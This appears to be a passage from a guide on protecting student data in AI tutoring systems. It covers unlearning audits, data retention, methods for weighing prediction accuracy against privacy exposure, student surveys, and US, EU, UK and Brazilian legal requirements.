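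The NeuralCD result is a clear failure by the standard of retraining, especially since Hou and colleagues had chosen the settings that produced the most forgetting. The attack was trained on the deleted students' mastery scores in the original model, then used to find the same students in the altered one. Its success shows that their scores had changed too little to hide them from someone who had seen the old ones, but not that a stranger could identify almost every deleted student.

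The KaNCD result is consistent with forgetting but doesn't prove it. Hou and colleagues didn't train a new attack on the altered model, and a new attack might have found traces that the old one missed. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue more generally that a failed membership attack doesn't show that a model has forgotten, because the model can represent unlearned records differently from records it has never seen. For example, reverse training might make a model unusually bad at predicting Ana. An attack that checks only for unusually good predictions would then miss her, even though her record could be found by checking for unusually bad ones.

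For the same reason, L-CODEC's score of 0.40 on KSCD is no better than 0.5. An attacker who reversed every guess would score 0.60. The audit also doesn't report how well the altered models still predicted answers, and an attack can also fail because the model is badly damaged. In the *PrivacyCD* experiments, a Hessian-based method cut prediction AUC on Math2 from 0.80 to 0.66.

A vendor can prevent much of this exposure by deleting the leaver's skills chart and student embedding. The attacker then has no mastery scores to read, and the only remaining exposure comes from any influence Ana's data may still have on the parameters that all students share. To check an approximate method of removing that influence, the vendor should fully retrain the model without her data at least once and run the same attacks on both models.

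### Set an expiry date for records and models

Deleting records by age takes less effort than any of these methods because nobody has to wait for a request or search for one child's records. Without a deletion deadline, data pile up, as seven years of Canvas messages did. After the PowerSchool breach, Ontario's privacy commissioner found that some institutions had kept personal information far longer than necessary and had not purged it regularly, according to CP24's *GTA school boards did not have reasonable measures* (2025).

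In Newfoundland and Labrador, the breach exposed the health-plan numbers of 244,917 current and former students. The province's education department had no authority to collect or keep them, according to OIPC Newfoundland and Labrador's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026).

EPIC, an American privacy group, argues in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) that holding less data is the best way to limit the harm from breaches. The FTC's final order against Illuminate, approved in June 2026, requires the company to publish a schedule stating why it collects each kind of information and when it will delete it.

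A vendor could also give its models expiry dates by training a new one every summer on the last two years of answers, then deleting the old model and its saved versions. Ana's influence would disappear two to three years after she left, depending on the month she left, even if nobody asked for her data to be removed. This works only if training starts from random values, because starting from last year's parameters would carry her influence forward.

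There is little direct evidence on how deleting last year's records affects a tutoring system, but the loss is probably small for skill estimates. If the platform deletes Ana's answers but keeps her mastery estimates, standard knowledge tracing works just as well. If it deletes both, her estimate for fractions returns to the starting value of 0.4, and two correct answers bring it back to about 0.95, so she does a couple of extra exercises per skill. Deleting both may even help if she has forgotten some fractions over the summer, since the old estimate would have let her skip practice she needed.

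The CaRe-KT experiments with shorter answer histories also suggest a small loss, but they shortened the histories by number of answers rather than by school year, and measured prediction rather than learning.

A conversational tutor may lose more from deletion, because notes on a recurring misunderstanding take longer to rebuild than a score. Removing DeepTutor's memory reduced personalisation, but the students were simulated. A school could check this in September by hiding last year's notes from the tutor for a random half of its students and comparing both halves on the same test at half-term. If the results are about the same, the school can delete the notes for everyone.

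## Weigh prediction against exposure and choose

If the September experiment shows that last year's notes help students a little, the school still has to decide whether that justifies keeping notes on every child. Most ways of protecting student data lead to a similar choice between a tutor that predicts or teaches slightly better and one that exposes less data. Measurements can rule out some options, but then someone has to judge how much exposure an improvement justifies, and whether some kinds of exposure are unacceptable however large the improvement.

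### A weighted sum, a cap or a Pareto front

A *weighted sum* turns the two goals into a single score:

score = performance − λ × exposure

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much performance a school would give up to reduce exposure. If exposure runs from 0 to 1 and AUC measures performance, a school with λ = 0.02 would give up 0.02 of AUC to go from full exposure to none. The school chooses the option with the highest score. Setting λ makes people state their preference openly, but a large enough gain in performance can outweigh any exposure. If the exposure score is an average, a small gain for everyone can even outweigh a serious exposure of one child.

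With a *cap*, the developer sets a limit on exposure and chooses the best-performing option within it. No gain in performance can justify exceeding the limit. But a cap of 0.39 rules out an option at 0.40 even if it teaches far better than the rest, and a cap of 0.5 gives the developer no reason to prefer an exposure of 0.2 to one of 0.49.

A *Pareto front* leaves out any option that another matches or beats on both goals and beats on at least one. People can choose among the remaining options without first agreeing on λ. But random variation in AUC can put an option on the front that doesn't belong there, and the front includes only options that someone tested.

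Plotting the trade-off between prediction and exposure can itself expose data. In *Together or Alone*, Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2017) studied two organisations that train a model together while each decides how strongly to protect its own records. Calculating exactly how that protection affects accuracy would require both sets of records in one place, which the organisations wanted to avoid, so Pejó and colleagues estimated the effect.

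### One choice between three designs

Tertulino and Almeida's AUC figures for ASSISTments allow a worked example. The choice is between their pooled network, the same network with federated learning, and a federated version that drops the embeddings and uses only the three summary figures about past answers.

The exposure scores below are assumptions, because the researchers didn't score exposure. The pooled network gets 1.0 because one server holds everyone's answers. The federated network gets 0.4 because the answers stay on the students' devices, but the server can still read each change to a student's embedding. The summary-only version gets 0.2 because none of its parameters belongs to a single student. The table also gives each design's overall score for a school with λ = 0.05.

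| Design | Assumed exposure | AUC, all students | Score | Per-student AUC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled network | 1.0 | 0.788 | 0.738 | 0.736 | 0.686 |
| Federated network | 0.4 | 0.777 | 0.757 | 0.734 | 0.714 |
| Federated, summary figures only | 0.2 | 0.779 | 0.769 | 0.720 | 0.710 |

Measured by AUC across all students, the summary-only version predicts better than the federated network and exposes less data, so the federated network is never the best choice for any positive λ. The school only has to decide whether the pooled network's extra 0.009 AUC over the summary-only version justifies 0.8 more exposure. The pooled network is the better choice if λ is below 0.009 / 0.8, or about 0.011, and the summary-only version is better above that.

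On per-student AUC, all three designs are on the Pareto front. The pooled network is the best choice when λ is below about 0.003 (0.002 / 0.6), the federated network between there and 0.07 (0.014 / 0.2), and the summary-only version above that. A school with λ = 0.05 would therefore choose a different design depending on which AUC it used, even with the same students, models and exposure scores.

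The choice of performance measure can change which option looks best, so the school should pick the measure that matches how it will use the predictions. Per-student AUC suits a tutor that chooses Ana's next exercise, and AUC across all students suits a list that ranks a class by need for extra help. The school has to set both the measure and the largest acceptable loss before it sees the results.

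The limits on λ are approximate. The gap of 0.002 between the pooled and federated networks could be zero, and the federated one would then be the best choice at any λ from just above zero up to 0.07. The upper limit depends heavily on the assumed exposures. If the federated network's exposure were 0.7, that network would be the best choice only for λ between about 0.007 and 0.028, and the school with λ = 0.05 would choose the summary-only version on both measures.

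The table also leaves out two good options. One is a federated network that keeps the skill embeddings but drops the student embeddings. In the test that used later answers to choose the best training round, its per-student AUC was 0.730, against 0.725 for the full federated network. That difference is about the size of the variation between runs, but the smaller network did no worse and exposes less student data.

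The other is to rank skills by their past success rates, which matches the summary-only version's 0.720 without a trained model. For choosing the next exercise, the summary-only version therefore adds exposure with no benefit.

A weighted sum can also exclude a reasonable compromise. With a per-student AUC of 0.722, the federated network would still be on the Pareto front, since it would predict better than the summary-only version and expose less than the pooled network. But it would beat the summary-only version only if λ were below 0.01, and the pooled network only if λ were above 0.023. No λ meets both conditions, so a school should look at the whole front before it applies a weight.

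### How Krause and Horvitz scored exposure

Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, extended their 2008 conference paper, which applied this kind of weighted sum to personalised web search. They measured the benefit of knowing something about a user in bits, where one bit halves the uncertainty about which page the user wants.

Their exposure score has two parts. The first, identifiability, is the probability that an outsider correctly names a user, averaged over users. The outsider sees the collected facts about the user and names the most likely person. The second part, sensitivity, comes from people's ratings of how much they would mind sharing each fact.

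They had a good reason not to measure identifiability in bits as well. The same number of bits can identify a student in a small group but leave her anonymous in a large one. Learning that a student is a girl removes about half the candidates, which is one bit in a group of any size. In a group of 600, this raises an outsider's chance of naming her from 1 in 600 to about 1 in 300. In a group of one girl and one boy, it raises the chance from 1 in 2 to certainty.

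Krause and Horvitz expected each further fact to improve the service less than the last and expose the user more, and their data mostly confirmed it. Exposure grows in the same way when someone joins Ana's profiles. The chance of naming her in her year group rises from 0.2% to 1.7% with the tutor's description, then to 20% when the reading app's is added, and one more detail probably identifies her. That last detail may be quite harmless by itself, so a school has to score the whole set of data fields together. If it approves them one at a time, it will underestimate the exposure.

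They tested the method on the search logs of 9,523 volunteers, with 31 possible facts about each user or search. The best set they found had seven facts, including age group and whether the user had made the same search before. It reduced uncertainty by about 1.4 bits. With more facts, the reduction levelled off at about 1.9 bits. Their algorithm first selected occupation, then dropped it, because people considered it sensitive and the other facts made it largely unnecessary. A full list of the topics that users had read about scored far below zero, because the combination often identified one person.

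To set λ, Krause and Horvitz ran a survey within Microsoft that drew 1,451 responses. Respondents rated how sensitive it would be to share their location at different levels of detail, from region to street address. They also said how much better search would have to become before they shared information of a given sensitivity. Krause and Horvitz used the search logs to measure how much each level of detail raised the chance of identification, and combined this with the survey answers to get a λ of about 5.12 bits. At that rate, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of identification has to yield roughly half a bit of benefit, which they equate with searching about 1.4 times as fast.

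A school could copy this procedure but not the number, which applies to adults searching the web. The survey also described a low-risk case, in which the search engine would use the information for one search and then discard it, whereas a tutor may keep a child's data for years. And people could answer that they would never share information of a given sensitivity. The median response sets one trade-off for the whole group, including people who gave that answer and so hadn't agreed to it.

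The average chance of identification can also be low even when one student is easy to identify. Krause and Horvitz describe a cap on this risk, such as k-anonymity, for users who want a guarantee.

### Choose ε from the harm a student might suffer

Differential privacy has its own version of this problem, because somebody has to choose the privacy budget ε. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, noted that published experiments used values from 0.01 to 7, often without explanation. They proposed working out ε from the harm that participants expect:

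1. Estimate E, the cost that a person would expect from a privacy breach even without taking part in the study. This is the size of the harm times its probability.
2. Taking part can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, so the expected cost rises by at most (e^ε − 1) × E.
3. Decide how large a rise is acceptable, and calculate the highest ε that respects it.
4. Check whether that ε still allows a useful result.

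In their student example, the published record of a graduate's courses and grades leads to a job that pays $12,500 less. They put the chance of this happening without the study at 1 in 1,000, so E, the expected cost without the study, is $12.50. If nobody's expected cost may rise by more than $10, ε can be at most ln(1 + 10/12.5), or about 0.59.

Hsu and colleagues then tried to estimate a percentage for the general population from 1,000 students' records, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence. No value of ε met all their conditions, because their cautious formula for sampling error misses that target with 1,000 students even without any noise added for privacy.

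A school that only wants the percentage among its own 1,000 students has no sampling error. The chance that the noise exceeds 5 percentage points is e^(−0.05 × 1,000 × ε), which falls to 5% at an ε of about 0.06. Any ε from 0.06 to 0.59 is accurate enough and keeps the extra harm below $10. The school has no use for more accuracy than that, so it should choose a value near 0.06, where the expected cost rises by at most 77 cents.

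The estimate of E should be based on the student with the most to lose. If exposure would cost a student with a disability ten times as much, E is $125 and the highest acceptable ε falls to 0.077. The school's result is still possible, but an ε of 0.5, which looked safe for the average student, would raise this student's expected cost by up to $81. Hsu and colleagues also use the highest cost, because otherwise the people with the most to lose might refuse to take part, though schoolchildren often can't refuse.

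This method lets a school explain its ε to parents, which is better than copying a value from another paper. But the probabilities are guesses, and it is hard to put a dollar figure on a child's humiliation in front of the class. The formula also assumes that the study will go ahead and counts only the extra harm from one person's participation, so it leaves out any harm from the published result itself, such as employers thinking less of everyone from the school.

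### Let people choose a point on the curve

A head teacher who can't put a number on λ may still be able to pick the best compromise from a curve. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on such choices. The software draws a hypothetical curve of the best accuracy at each level of privacy, and the person picks a point on it. The software uses that choice to update its estimate of how much the person values accuracy and privacy, then draws the curve likely to be most informative next.

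Between these questions, it trains a model at one privacy level to learn the shape of the real curve. It focuses on the levels the person is likely to prefer, so the developer doesn't have to calculate the whole curve.

A few trained models can be enough because the curve tends to be S-shaped when ε is on a logarithmic scale. Yang and colleagues derive this for a simple logistic regression:

accuracy = 1 − 0.5 × e^(−C × ε)

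C depends on the data and the model. With C = 10, accuracy is 55% at ε = 0.01, 82% at ε = 0.1 and almost 100% at ε = 1. Halving ε from 1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers it by 12. Many real models have a similar flat stretch, though below 100%, where a developer can strengthen privacy with almost no loss of accuracy. A vendor that reports accuracy at only one ε may be hiding such a stretch.

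The method divides privacy and accuracy by their weights and takes the smaller result as the score, so very high accuracy can't make up for poor privacy. Any point on the front can score highest, including compromises that a weighted sum misses.

In tests on six real datasets, the method found the preferred balance with less computing and fewer questions than methods that ask people to compare two options at a time. But the people were simulated, and their choices followed the same mathematical rule that the method assumes. Real parents and teachers may be less consistent. Yang and colleagues designed the method for developers rather than for the people whose data the model uses. Yang and colleagues trust the development team with the data and count only what the final model could reveal, so a school that worries about the vendor's own staff would have to account for that exposure separately.

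### What students accept

Three surveys help with setting λ, although none gives a number for it. The most relevant, *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 330 students in Grades 7 to 11 at three Chinese state schools about what an AI maths tutor may use to decide when to help.

| Data the tutor may use | Students willing |
|---|---|
| Steps in solving a problem | 74.5% |
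| Frequent kinds of mistake | 73.0% |
| Time stuck on a problem | 55.2% |
| Whether the student is paying attention | 34.8% |
| None of these | 8.5% |

When students were asked in general about help from a tutor that watches their work, 61.3% found it acceptable and 8.2% did not. Few accepted the data collection that attention tracking requires, and few wanted the help it would make possible. Only 23.0% wanted the tutor to step in when they were distracted, compared with 73.7% when they were stuck partway through a problem.

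These answers support a higher λ for attention data than for mistakes. They don't amount to consent, since about 84 of the 330 students were unwilling to share even their problem-solving steps. Teachers passed on the invitations, which may have made students more agreeable. Students may also feel differently about a real tutor than about one in a questionnaire.

Soffer and Cohen (2024), in *Privacy versus pedagogy*, surveyed 1,014 students at three Israeli higher education institutions in March 2020. While 68.3% would share data for teaching purposes, 51.2% opposed giving the institution full access to their academic data. Their willingness to share depended on what they would get in return, averaging 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 for feedback on assignments and 2.19 for suggested study partners.

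Ratings also depended on who would see the data. Access for lecturers averaged 2.87 out of 5, for university management 2.13 and for librarians 1.82. A single λ for "sharing student data" would hide these differences, so a school should score each recipient separately.

Students who trusted the institution to manage their data were more willing to share it, while knowledge of privacy law made almost no difference. Younger students were slightly more willing than older ones. These findings are a reason to be cautious about basing a child's λ on the child's own willingness to share, which may partly reflect trust that a breach would destroy. But the average participant was almost 30, so we can't tell from the survey how twelve-year-olds would answer.

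Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, measured privacy by the harms it prevents. They showed 400 college and university students one of two scenarios, in which AI infers personal data and uses it to predict either who will drop out of a course or who should get a job. Each student rated 14 possible harms, such as bias, stereotyping, manipulation and stress, for six types of data, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree that the harm would occur) to 2 (strongly agree).

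Students expected almost all of the harms when AI used their demographics, emotional state or impairments. They also expected harm when AI used their motivation or creativity in education, but not in hiring. Yet they mostly didn't consider motivation or creativity private. An exposure score based only on how private a fact is would therefore be fairly low for motivation, even though students expect using it to predict dropout to hurt them.

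The 14 ratings rose and fell together closely enough that Gajavalli and colleagues suggest adding them up to measure total privacy harm. A school could use these totals to rank types of data by exposure. However, the totals measure students' fears rather than actual harm, and averages hide large differences. When asked whether using data on emotional state would invade privacy, women in the dropout scenario averaged 1.00 and men 0.28. The women also rated all 14 harms from using data on impairments higher than the men did.

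### The objection to trading a child's privacy at all

Some people would reject these calculations because, in their view, a child's privacy is a right that shouldn't be weighed against better prediction. A school may not read a pupil's diary just because doing so would raise the class's marks. With any finite λ, however, a large enough gain in AUC would justify reading it.

Prices also make more sense when the owner can refuse to sell. Ana can't refuse, and neither she nor her parents set the price. Gajavalli and colleagues argue that consent notices have made privacy worse even for adults, who face more requests than they can consider and can't realistically avoid digital services. A λ calculated from their consent choices would partly measure how few alternatives they had.

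Some exposure may also be wrong no matter how small it is. Suppose a teacher and an advertiser each learn that Ana is anxious about tests. A score like the outsider's chance of naming her would be the same in both cases. But the teacher may use the fact to help her, while the advertiser may use it to sell her something when she is worried. Halving the advertiser's access would lower the score without making the practice acceptable.

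Defenders of weighing reply that every design implies a weight, even if nobody writes it down. On the figures above, a school that uses the pooled network to choose exercises acts as if λ were below 0.003, while one that uses the summary-only version acts as if it were above 0.07. Collecting no answers also involves a trade-off, because the tutor then can't adapt to a child who needs help, and children also have a claim to be taught well. Parents can at least argue with λ if the school states it; otherwise the vendor's default settings will probably determine it.

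This reply is persuasive when both designs are acceptable, as in the choice between keeping Ana's latest 20 answers and keeping her latest 50. It doesn't show that people would give up anything for enough in return. A parent who refuses to sell a child's medical record for $100 may refuse any amount. People can exclude some options before they compare the rest, and no finite λ describes that decision.

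### Rule out some uses, set caps, then compare

A school can take much of the objection seriously and still compare designs if it first forbids certain uses outright. For example, it might forbid giving tutoring data to advertisers or using a child's questions to the tutor as evidence in a disciplinary case. It then rules out any tutor that depends on a forbidden use, however well that tutor predicts.

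The school then caps each student's exposure rather than the average across students. For example, it could require that an outsider have at most a 1 in 20 chance of identifying any student from a released dataset. The law already forbids some uses of data and caps others, and the school can add stricter limits. The school then uses a weighted sum or a Pareto front to compare only the designs that meet all these limits.

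Caps don't fully satisfy the objection. Choosing a limit of 1 in 20 over 1 in 50 still involves some weighing. A cap also permits exposure below the limit even when that exposure brings no benefit, which is hard to defend if privacy is a right. The school can deal with this by adding a rule to choose the design with the least exposure among those that perform practically the same.

This rule uses a margin instead of λ, here 0.01 of AUC, which Tertulino and Almeida treat as the smallest difference that matters. On AUC across all students, the summary-only version is 0.009 behind the pooled network, so the rule selects it. On per-student AUC it is 0.016 behind, which exceeds the margin, so the rule selects the federated network, which is only 0.002 behind. The school with λ = 0.05 made the same choices. A margin of 0.01 is still a judgement, but teachers may find it easier to discuss than an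 exchange rate.

### Who should decide

The vendor has to supply the measurements, because nobody else can train and test all the versions of its tutor. It shouldn't decide how to weigh prediction against exposure, since it benefits from having more data and suffers little when a child's record leaks. Teachers are better placed to choose the performance measure because they know how they will use a prediction.

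People who answer to families should decide which uses to forbid and where to set the caps. This could be a school board that includes parents and takes advice from a data protection specialist. A majority vote could still overlook students who have more to lose. Even if most parents are comfortable with a tutor that infers disabilities, the few parents whose children have a disability may have good reasons to object. The board should therefore base each cap on the worst-affected students, as with the estimate of E.

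Students should have a say too. The Chinese students sensibly distinguished between data about their work and data about their attention. But students' willingness to share data shouldn't settle the matter, because a twelve-year-old can't easily foresee who might read a profile ten years later. One workable rule is that students can make the limits stricter but not looser. If Ana's year group rejects attention tracking, the school turns it off, but the school doesn't let an advertiser see the group's messages in return for a free tutor, even if the students vote for it.

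Parents, teachers and students could meet in separate groups and each choose a point on the trade-off curve. If all three groups choose nearly the same point, the school has a reasonable basis for its decision. If they don't, the board should ask why, because averaging their choices could produce a compromise that none of them supports. The groups may have different risks in mind, such as a data breach for parents and students falling behind for teachers.

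## Meet the legal requirements

An AI tutor must comply with the law as well as the school board's limits. The legal requirements depend on the country, the student's age and whether the school or the family chose the tutor. They also change often, so a school should check them with a lawyer before it signs a contract.

Three layers of US law apply to student data. FERPA, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, governs student records at schools that take federal education money. COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, governs companies that collect personal data online from children under 13. Many states also have student-privacy laws that apply directly to education software companies.

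In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both schools and vendors, and the AI Act adds duties for certain uses of AI. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a children's code for online services. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, resembles the GDPR. A newer Brazilian law, the ECA Digital, covers children's use of digital services and took effect in March 2026.

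### Who can consent

Under FERPA, a school normally needs a parent's written consent before it gives anyone identifiable information from a student's records. This right passes to the student at 18 or on entering higher education. Most AI tutors get their data without consent through the *school-official exception*, which lets a school treat an outside company much like a member of staff. The company has to meet four conditions:

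- It does work that the school would otherwise give to its own employees.
- The school directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records.
- The company uses the records only for the purpose the school shared them for, and passes them on only with the school's authorisation.
- It fits the description of a school official with a "legitimate educational interest" in the notice that the school sends parents each year.

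An American public school could therefore give Ana's maths records to a tutoring company without asking her parents. Direct control is the hardest condition to meet in practice. A school can rarely see what happens on a vendor's servers, so its control depends mostly on the contract.

Under COPPA, a company must get verifiable consent from a parent before it collects personal data from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has long advised that a school may consent for parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. In 2024 the FTC proposed adding this provision for school consent to its regulations, but the final amendments, the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), left it out. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), the FTC wanted to avoid a conflict with the US Department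 of Education's planned changes to the FERPA regulations.

School consent therefore still rests on guidance, which the FTC can withdraw much more easily than a regulation. Asking every parent for consent would be impractical. Clym's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026) cites a count of 2,982 different education tools used by the average American school district in 2024–25. If only 1% of them needed a parent's approval, a family could get about 30 forms.

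A bill before Congress, COPPA 2.0, would extend COPPA to students aged 13 to 16, restrict targeted advertising, and let families request the deletion of personal data. The Senate passed its version unanimously on 5 March 2026, according to *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage* (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2026). The House passed its version on 29 June as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act. *June 2026 Redline Comparison* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) found that the House text had moved closer to the Senate's on consent.

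Both chambers must pass the same text before it can become law. The last step reported in Brookings' *Congress should make children's privacy the on-ramp to a national privacy law* was a Senate committee's work on five children's online safety bills on 5 August. COPPA's protection therefore still ends on a child's thirteenth birthday. Parker Poe's *How the KIDS Act Debate Signals Where Privacy Law Is Heading* (2026) explains that stronger state laws would stay in force if the House version becomes law.

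Schools in Europe rely less on consent. The GDPR offers several legal grounds for using personal data, and a state school usually relies on its public task of teaching. Consent is a poor fit for Ana's homework because it has to be freely given, and she can't refuse the work. Consent matters more when a company offers a tutor directly to children. If the company relies on it, a parent must approve for any child below an age that each EU country sets between 13 and 16. Britain's limit is 13.

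Brazil's LGPD requires any use of children's data to serve their best interests. The law mentions parental consent, but the regulator decided in 2023 that organisations can also use other legal grounds if the child's best interests come first.

### What vendors may do with the data

In the United States, state laws set the clearest limits on commercial use of student data. California's K–12 Pupil Online Personal Information Protection Act (KOPIPA) bars operators of school services from selling students' data, using it for targeted advertising, or building student profiles for non-school purposes. It expressly allows adaptive learning. A vendor may therefore use Ana's fraction mistakes to choose her next exercise, but not to advertise a summer course to her parents.

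These American limits restrict what vendors can use student data for, but do much less to restrict vendors to the data they need. A demographic field that improves AUC by 0.001 can still serve a school purpose. COPPA does forbid companies from making a child disclose more than an activity reasonably requires, but it covers only children under 13.

The GDPR goes further, because its data minimisation rule limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. A removal test is good evidence of what is necessary. If a tutor chooses exercises equally well without demographic data, the vendor will struggle to call that data necessary for the job. The GDPR also requires data protection "by design and by default", so a tutor has to start with its least intrusive settings, with optional tracking off until the school switches it on.

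Before an organisation starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk, it must write a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. A tutor that profiles a whole school of children will very probably need one. The data-flow map, the removal tests and the results of test attacks belong in it. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the school has to consult the regulator before the processing starts.

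Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a college place has such an effect, but choosing Ana's next exercise almost certainly doesn't. The article may apply even if a person signs off on the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, producing a dropout score could be an automated decision if a college relies heavily on it to reject applicants.

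Britain has loosened this rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most such decisions automatically if they tell people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Under the same Act, online services that children are likely to use must now take children's need for extra protection into account in their design.

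The ICO's children's code requires services to set privacy settings to high by default and to keep profiling off unless they have a compelling reason, taking account of the child's best interests. A tutor that can't adapt without a skill profile probably has a compelling reason to build one, but not to profile students so it can recommend other products.

Brazil's ECA Digital is stricter about advertising. It bans companies from profiling anyone under 18, or analysing their emotions, for commercial advertising. Unlike KOPIPA, it isn't limited to school services, and parents can't waive the ban by giving consent.

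### When the EU treats a tutor as high-risk

The AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current wording. In education, the list covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. The entry on learning outcomes applies "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". Taken literally, this describes Ana's tutor, which evaluates her answer and uses the result to pick her next exercise.

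The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) reads the entry much more narrowly. It separates summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a student improve while learning. Under the draft, software that adjusts difficulty, tutors that give feedback and dashboards that track progress are not high-risk.

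How a school uses a system's output can affect whether the system is high-risk. In one of the draft's examples, a learning assistant gives formative feedback and writes a report on each student at the end of a unit. The assistant is high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to decide grades. The draft also counts placement in a particular course or learning pathway as a form of admission or assignment. If Ana's school used her mastery estimate of 0.775 to put her in a lower maths class, the system could become high-risk even though the software hadn't changed.

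The Act exempts listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A tutor built on learner profiles therefore can't use this exemption if it falls under one of the education entries. Profiling alone doesn't put a tutor on the list, though, and both vendors and critics sometimes confuse these two points.

The Commission's narrow reading is sensible as policy, because the broad one would classify nearly every adaptive exercise book as a high-risk system. But it fits the wording less well. The draft lists personalised learning pathways as one use of an evaluation, then excludes systems that personalise pathways this way on the grounds that they don't make final decisions. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could disagree. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the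 end of 2026, so a vendor should keep a written explanation of its classification and review it then.

The duties for these high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027. The GDPR's duties already apply, whether or not a system is classed as high-risk.

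The AI Act's ban on inferring students' emotions also applies already, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit the ban to inference from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and include students' attention among their examples. A European school that used webcams to detect boredom, as in Bodonhelyi and colleagues' experiments, would probably break the law, even with federated learning. A language model that inferred from Ana's messages that she is anxious would fall outside the ban because it works from text, although the note in her profile would be much the same.

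### Whether student data may train a model

FERPA dates from 1974 and doesn't mention machine learning models. Using a school's records to improve the tutor for that school is arguably part of the service it asked for, but training a separate product for other customers is much harder to fit within the purpose for which the school shared the data.

When the FTC explained the amended COPPA rule, it said that giving a child's data to a third party to train AI is not integral to a service and needs separate parental consent. A tutor may send Ana's question to an outside language model to get a reply, because the reply is the service. If the model's provider also keeps her question to train its next model, the vendor needs her parents' permission for that. Under the FTC's guidance, a school probably can't give this permission on the parents' behalf, since training someone else's general model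 isn't an educational purpose of the school.

State laws often leave a route through de-identified data. KOPIPA, for example, lets a company use de-identified student data to improve educational products.

Under the GDPR, the school is the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, and a vendor that follows the school's instructions is a *processor*. A vendor that trains a model for its own benefit becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal ground, which can't be the school's teaching task, and it has to tell the students. A school that agrees to let its data train a shared model should say so in the contract and include the training in its impact assessment.

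The trained model may contain personal data too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Its developer has to show that extraction or queries are very unlikely to reveal people's data. Membership inference tests can provide some of this evidence. The Board also said that regulators could, in some cases, order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully.

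In July 2024 the Brazilian regulator ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to conditions that included leaving out the data of users under 18. The case concerned social media, but the regulator's reasoning would apply at least as strongly to children's schoolwork.

### How long to keep records, and what to delete

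None of these laws sets a specific number of days for keeping a tutoring log. The amended COPPA rule requires companies to keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for, and never indefinitely. They must also have a written retention policy that states why they collect the data, why the business needs to keep it and when they will delete it. National Law Review's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments* (2025) gives 22 April 2026 as the compliance deadline, so an American vendor with pupils under 13 should already have this policy, and asking to see it is an easy first check.

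The GDPR has a similar rule for students of any age. A vendor can't justify keeping Ana's messages for years by saying they might be useful one day. The suggested limits of 20 to 50 answers and four weeks of messages are probably stricter than most regulators would demand, but a school that has tested them can easily explain its choice.

The right to demand deletion varies more. FERPA lets parents see a student's records and ask the school to correct errors, but doesn't let them demand deletion. COPPA lets parents of younger children ask for it, while KOPIPA requires a company to delete data when the school asks. A California parent of a 14-year-old would therefore normally have to persuade the school to request deletion.

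The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, including when they consented to an online service as children. There are exceptions, for example when a school needs a record for its public task, which will often cover final marks but probably not a chat about fractions. The right also applies to backups, though the ICO accepts that deleted data may remain in them for a while if nobody uses it and the backup is later overwritten. A 90-day expiry date fits this much better than an archive kept indefinitely.

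No law on this list mentions machine unlearning. If a model's parameters contain personal data about Ana, her right to erasure could apply to them, but regulators haven't said how much her data may still influence the model afterwards. A vendor can reasonably defend deleting her student embedding at once and retraining every summer without her data, but one that relies on an approximate unlearning method needs test results to support it.

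### What has to happen after a breach

Neither FERPA nor COPPA requires a vendor to tell parents about a breach, but state laws do, with different deadlines. In New York, a school's contractor has seven days to tell the school after it discovers a breach, and the school then has 60 days to tell families. Parents could wait more than two months even if the contractor and the school both meet their deadlines.

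Under the GDPR, the vendor must tell the school about a data breach without undue delay. The school then has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to students is high, the school must tell them too. The first report may be incomplete, which matters for chat logs because working out what is in years of messages can take months, as the University of Melbourne found. In Brazil, organisations have three working days to notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach could cause those people significant harm.

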